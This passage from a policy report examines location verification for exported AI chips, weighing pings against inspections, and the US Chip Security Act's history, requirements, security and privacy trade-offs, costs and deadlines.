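| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends chips away for examination | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the holder's chips | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, nearby networks or ping timing | Only ping timing met all four |

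Some of the rejected methods were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. For now, only visits and pings do.

Fleet Intelligence falls between two of these families. It is ping-based verification only if it uses a timed reply as well as a signed identity. Without the timing, it is an inventory tool with an unusually good identity check, and its location data are only as reliable as the operator who entered them. CSET's favourable verdict on pings therefore may not apply to what Nvidia will require of neoclouds.

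To choose between inspections and pings, the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In each one, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

The result is plausible because each additional inspection costs about as much as the last, since somebody must travel to the site, while a landmark can time one more chip for almost nothing. If, purely for illustration, a visit cost $10,000 and a year of timing cost $300,000, that $300,000 would pay for either one visit to each of 30 sites or a year of daily checks on every connected chip in the region.

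The result holds in every scenario the researchers modeled, but those scenarios cover only the range of assumptions they chose. The result is also a comparison of averages per dollar, so pings could be the cheaper way to find the first thousand diverted chips and still miss the chips of a careful smuggler, whom only a visit would catch. The comparison also depends on what counts as detection, because a diverted chip that never answers a ping is only under suspicion until somebody visits the site to confirm it.

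CSET's Feldgoise said that ping-based verification has "serious limitations" and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and to make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to spend money to evade them. He said the size of the deterrent effect is unknowable.

### The price of a ping

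In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nobody had yet built such a system for AI chips, but the estimate suggests that the technology is cheap enough to try. Two years later, CSET researchers compared costs across millions of scenarios, and their result supports the view that the technology is a better use of money than inspections alone.

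The IAPS estimate is believable for the landmarks themselves. If a million chips each exchanged 20 messages a day with each of five landmarks, there would be 100 million exchanges a day, or about 1,200 a second, which ordinary rented servers can handle.

Nvidia and its rivals would also have to write and maintain the software, and data-centre operators would have to open their networks to the landmarks and explain why any machine stopped responding.

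False alarms may be the largest expense. If one chip in a thousand looked suspicious each month for an innocent reason, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, nearly as many as the end-use checks that BIS completes in a year. Many of the alarms would come from the same buildings, because chips at one site share a connection, so fewer visits would be needed. The proposal would reduce the number of visits further by repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the results stayed suspicious. It also suggests checking the network's layout with internet providers before opening an investigation.

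Under Nvidia's approach, the company that sold the chips would also run the landmarks, time the chips' replies and check their signatures. This gives it the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer that pays its own auditor. The proposal spreads the landmarks across several providers and regions so that the system still works if some landmarks are faulty or some providers are dishonest. BIS could run a few landmarks of its own and compare their results with Nvidia's. It would need the certificates that match the chips' secret keys, and chip owners would have to let its messages through their firewalls.

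## The Chip Security Act: making location checks compulsory

Nvidia decides which customers must use its tracking software and what happens if they refuse. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would give those decisions to the Commerce Department. It would cover nearly all advanced data-centre chips that go abroad under US export controls, whoever designed them.

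### From a Senate bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 8 May 2025. The House version followed a week later, with four Republican and four Democratic sponsors led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan. The sponsors soon began to soften the bill. In a marked-up U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 2025, they extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year and added audits to the list of acceptable checks. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, drawn up at the end of August, would have attached the bill to that year's defence act, but the act passed without it.

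The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that Congress needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry's comments.

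The sponsors then turned back to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026)). The same month, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. By November the White House had worked with lawmakers on the three bills but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

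On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed to put all three bills in the final package. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Eastland that the bills had changed minimally. When she reported this on 4 December, the leaders had not yet released the text, and the package still had to pass Congress and reach President Trump.

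The Chip Security Act's chances of becoming law look good. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that raises defence spending. But in the previous year's negotiations, Nvidia and the White House got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed.

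### What the June 2026 text requires

Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the Act for the House defence bill on 28 June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version covers chips and computers in the main export classifications for advanced AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, along with some related products. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything the maker does not design or market for data centres. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, or to a factory such as TSMC's that makes chips to another company's design. The final text may differ in its details.

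Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Four kinds qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the end user is authorised to keep the chips
- periodic statements, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
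- pings from a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern

The statements, which the text calls "attestations", are promises by a company rather than messages signed by a chip. To use this option, an American company must show that it keeps continuous control of the hardware, including repairs and disposal. Amazon could probably do this for its own data centre in Johor, but a server maker that sells to a local cloud company could not.

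Commerce chooses among the four options and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept a yearly statement from Microsoft and require pings from a young cloud company in Thailand. Commerce could comply with the June text without tagging any chips, although Senator Elizabeth Warren described the goal as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States".

The department may also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, in effect a chip registry, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, transports or guards the chips. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department should be required to keep this record because it could later help to verify a treaty.

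### What changed after May 2025

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required check | Location verification on every covered chip | Any of the four mechanisms |
| Main deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What it must detect | Not defined beyond location | Illegal diversion to a country of concern |
| Reporting diversion | Licence holders must report promptly | Commerce "may" create a duty |
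| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling diverted chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they work | No such study |
| Waiver | None | Allowed on competitiveness and security grounds |

The reporting duty has weakened most. The 2025 text required a licence holder to tell BIS if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, told Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. Three months later the wording was "may include". The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer from the week of 30 November, describes notification as a requirement, so the negotiators may have restored it.

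The newer duty would be stronger in one respect. A company would have to report if a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The company would therefore have to account for a chip that stopped responding, whereas under the 2025 version it could have waited for evidence of diversion.

But the 2026 text covers only diversion to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. The 2025 duty would also have covered a server that moved without permission from Malaysia to Thailand, or from a declared user to an undeclared one next door. Many smuggling routes start with such a move, so a check that detects only arrival in China may find the chips too late to recover them.

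The June text would also give Commerce more control over how much it has to do. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them to the extent consistent with the recommendations that Commerce itself sends to Congress beforehand. If its officials recommend little more than paperwork, outsiders would have few ways to demand more, because the June text also exempts these decisions from most court review.

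### Back doors and kill switches

Any channel that reports on a chip might also help an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a think tank, warned in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that makers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so someone who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in military systems or critical infrastructure. A worse flaw could let an attacker disable the chips. The centre was criticising the 2025 text, in particular the study of ways to change how diverted chips work.

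Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's performance, such as a kill switch, which shuts a chip down remotely, or geofencing, which stops it working outside an approved area. It also would not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity or needs physical changes to the hardware.

These clauses prevent anyone from reading the act as an order to install kill switches, but they are weaker than a ban. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, and the bill leaves open whether the department could use those powers to demand a kill switch.

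Much of the security risk depends on where engineers put the location check. A flaw in firmware that every chip carries could affect American chips, even though the law does not apply to them. If the check is a program that only foreign operators install, American data centres can leave it out, but smugglers can erase it. A check that can only sign and return a message gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts commands. Commerce could reduce the risk considerably by requiring checks that only sign and return messages, and by publishing the code for others to test.

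Foreign buyers' trust is harder to secure through an American statute. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for chip tracking, and claims by American experts that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer wrote the following week that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

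Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead of Nvidia's, so its suspicion is weak evidence of a back door. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf might still ask what a future American government could add. But they already depend on Nvidia for firmware updates, which could change a chip's behaviour with or without this law. A location check adds little to that dependence, though a law that lets Washington specify what the software does may make the dependence feel more political.

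In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who is one of the bill's sponsors, told Reuters that he also wanted rules to prevent a chip from starting up without a valid export licence. Such a rule would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas a location check can only reveal that it is missing. But honest customers' chips might also stop working if the licensing system failed or Washington withdrew its approval during a trade dispute. The June text goes in the other direction, and Congress would probably need to pass a new law to adopt Foster's plan.

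### What a location reply reveals

A location ping needs very little telemetry, the data that a machine automatically sends about itself. The verifier has to know which chip is answering, how long the reply took and what network address to contact.

Even so, repeated replies from all of a company's chips would reveal much the same secrets as a chip registry, and the information would stay current. A rival with access to the replies could see a new data hall start up, or hardware go offline, months before the company announced it.

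Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check requires. It sends health readings every minute by default, and someone could probably use them to work out when a customer starts a large training run, how long it lasts and when it fails. The readings don't help show that a chip is outside China. A daily identity check and a few timed messages would be enough for that, so Commerce could forbid companies from making the health readings a condition of compliance.

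The verifier can also give BIS only part of what it learns. For a chip in Johor that answers within a few milliseconds, BIS needs only the serial number and the conclusion that the chip is too close to Singapore to be in China. The network address and exact timing could stay with the verifier for a few weeks, unless the chip fails the check and BIS opens an inquiry. This would hide the layout of a customer's network but not the number of chips the customer owns. Operators of secret or disconnected sites could use audits instead.

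Huizenga's text leaves most of this to Commerce. The department must consult privacy experts, propose how companies will share information securely, and explain how the rules will work in countries whose laws require data to stay within their borders. An explicit duty to prioritise confidentiality appears only in the clauses on later improvements, although the first pings would raise the same problem. Export law's existing confidentiality rules would apply from the start, but they may not reassure foreign customers, because in November 2026 a House committee published licensing records that the same law normally keeps secret.

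### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

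That is the recollection of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, who acknowledged that the representatives had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, but its later conduct supports him. Besides making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, it has promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So for some customers, Nvidia plans to do two of the things the bill would let Commerce require.

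The association's objection was stronger against the 2025 bill, which would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Even now, Fleet Intelligence cannot prove the identity of H100s and H200s, and Nvidia's progress does not prove that AMD or a smaller designer could do the same. Under the 2026 text, a company could use audits where pings do not work, and Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Compliance therefore seems feasible, though it could be expensive.

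Nvidia has not said it supports compulsory tracking, which would go further than its own programme. Under the bill, AMD's customers as well as Nvidia's would violate the main export control law if they broke the rules.

### Cost and lost sales

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mainly for ten extra BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. Ten people could write the rules and answer applications but could not inspect data centres across the world. If Commerce relies on audits, exporters and their customers will have to pay for most of them.

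The office also expected the cost to the private sector to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which it has to report a large burden. That estimate covers only companies that need no licence and have to give Commerce information on request. It leaves out the cost of audits and pings for licensed chips, because the budget rules do not count conditions on a licence, which nobody is entitled to. Those costs could be most of the total, so the mechanisms could cost more than $214 million a year.

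Industry groups worry more about losing customers, since a buyer who dislikes being tracked could choose a Chinese chip that comes with no such condition. To address this, the June text would let Commerce apply light checks in countries where diversion is unlikely, or waive the requirements altogether. For a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had failed to deal with the supply of foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

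Supporters argue that tracking would increase sales. Cotton's bill expressed the hope that verified chips would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. Proponents quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026, said the United States could then sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. But the bill does not guarantee any customer easier access. It only calls for Commerce to include any recommendations for looser controls in its reports, and the department could make none.

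The same news report described a letter in which tracking companies disputed that the bill would hurt American sales. These companies know the technology well, but they would profit from a law that made exporters buy it. Their letter is therefore better evidence that suppliers exist than that customers will not mind tracking.

Advocacy groups have less to gain commercially. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill because of repeated smuggling by China, and Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar case in July (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). The alleged smuggling through Super Micro's customer supports their view that signed promises are too weak. It also shows that a law might change little if poor inspections are enough to satisfy it.

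### Periodic audits and long deadlines

Rehman objects that audits need only be "periodic". She wants random or short-notice visits, which would be harder to stage than the one in the Super Micro case. She is right about the wording, which sets no minimum number of visits and doesn't say who must carry them out. Read on its own, the phrase "audits or inventories" could cover a count by the buyer's own staff.

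The bill requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification", and a visit announced weeks ahead arguably does not. Commerce can still fix this without a change to the law by writing random selection, short notice and independent inspectors into its rule. The June text does not oblige it to do so. The backlog of supercomputer visits after 1998 is a reason to set a schedule for visits as well.

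Her second criticism concerns the deadlines. If Trump signed the bill on 15 December 2026, the latest dates under the June text would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the chosen mechanisms | 210 days | 13 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 11 September 2027 |
| Final rule takes effect | One year | 15 December 2027 |
| First assessment of possible improvements | Two years | 15 December 2028 |
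| Improved mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Two years after the assessment | 15 December 2030 |

Cotton's bill would have required location verification by 13 June 2027 and any improvements by the end of 2029. Rehman, who fears that powerful AI will arrive sooner than that, thinks even the first deadline is far too late.

The first year's schedule is tight for a government agency. Commerce would have 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect comments, answer them and revise its text, and the bureau responsible, BIS, has lost many of its experienced staff. BIS does not always collect comments first, though. It put the November 2026 rule into force before asking for them.

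The six extra months would also allow more smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out at about 226,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 113,000 in six months. The checks would not have stopped all of that smuggling, so the delay would add less than the six-month total.

The requirement applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands. Commerce could ask for the location of chips already abroad, but owners who keep them would not have to add a security mechanism. Chips shipped before the final rule takes effect could therefore go without one for their whole working lives, which gives Commerce a good reason to finish the rule early.
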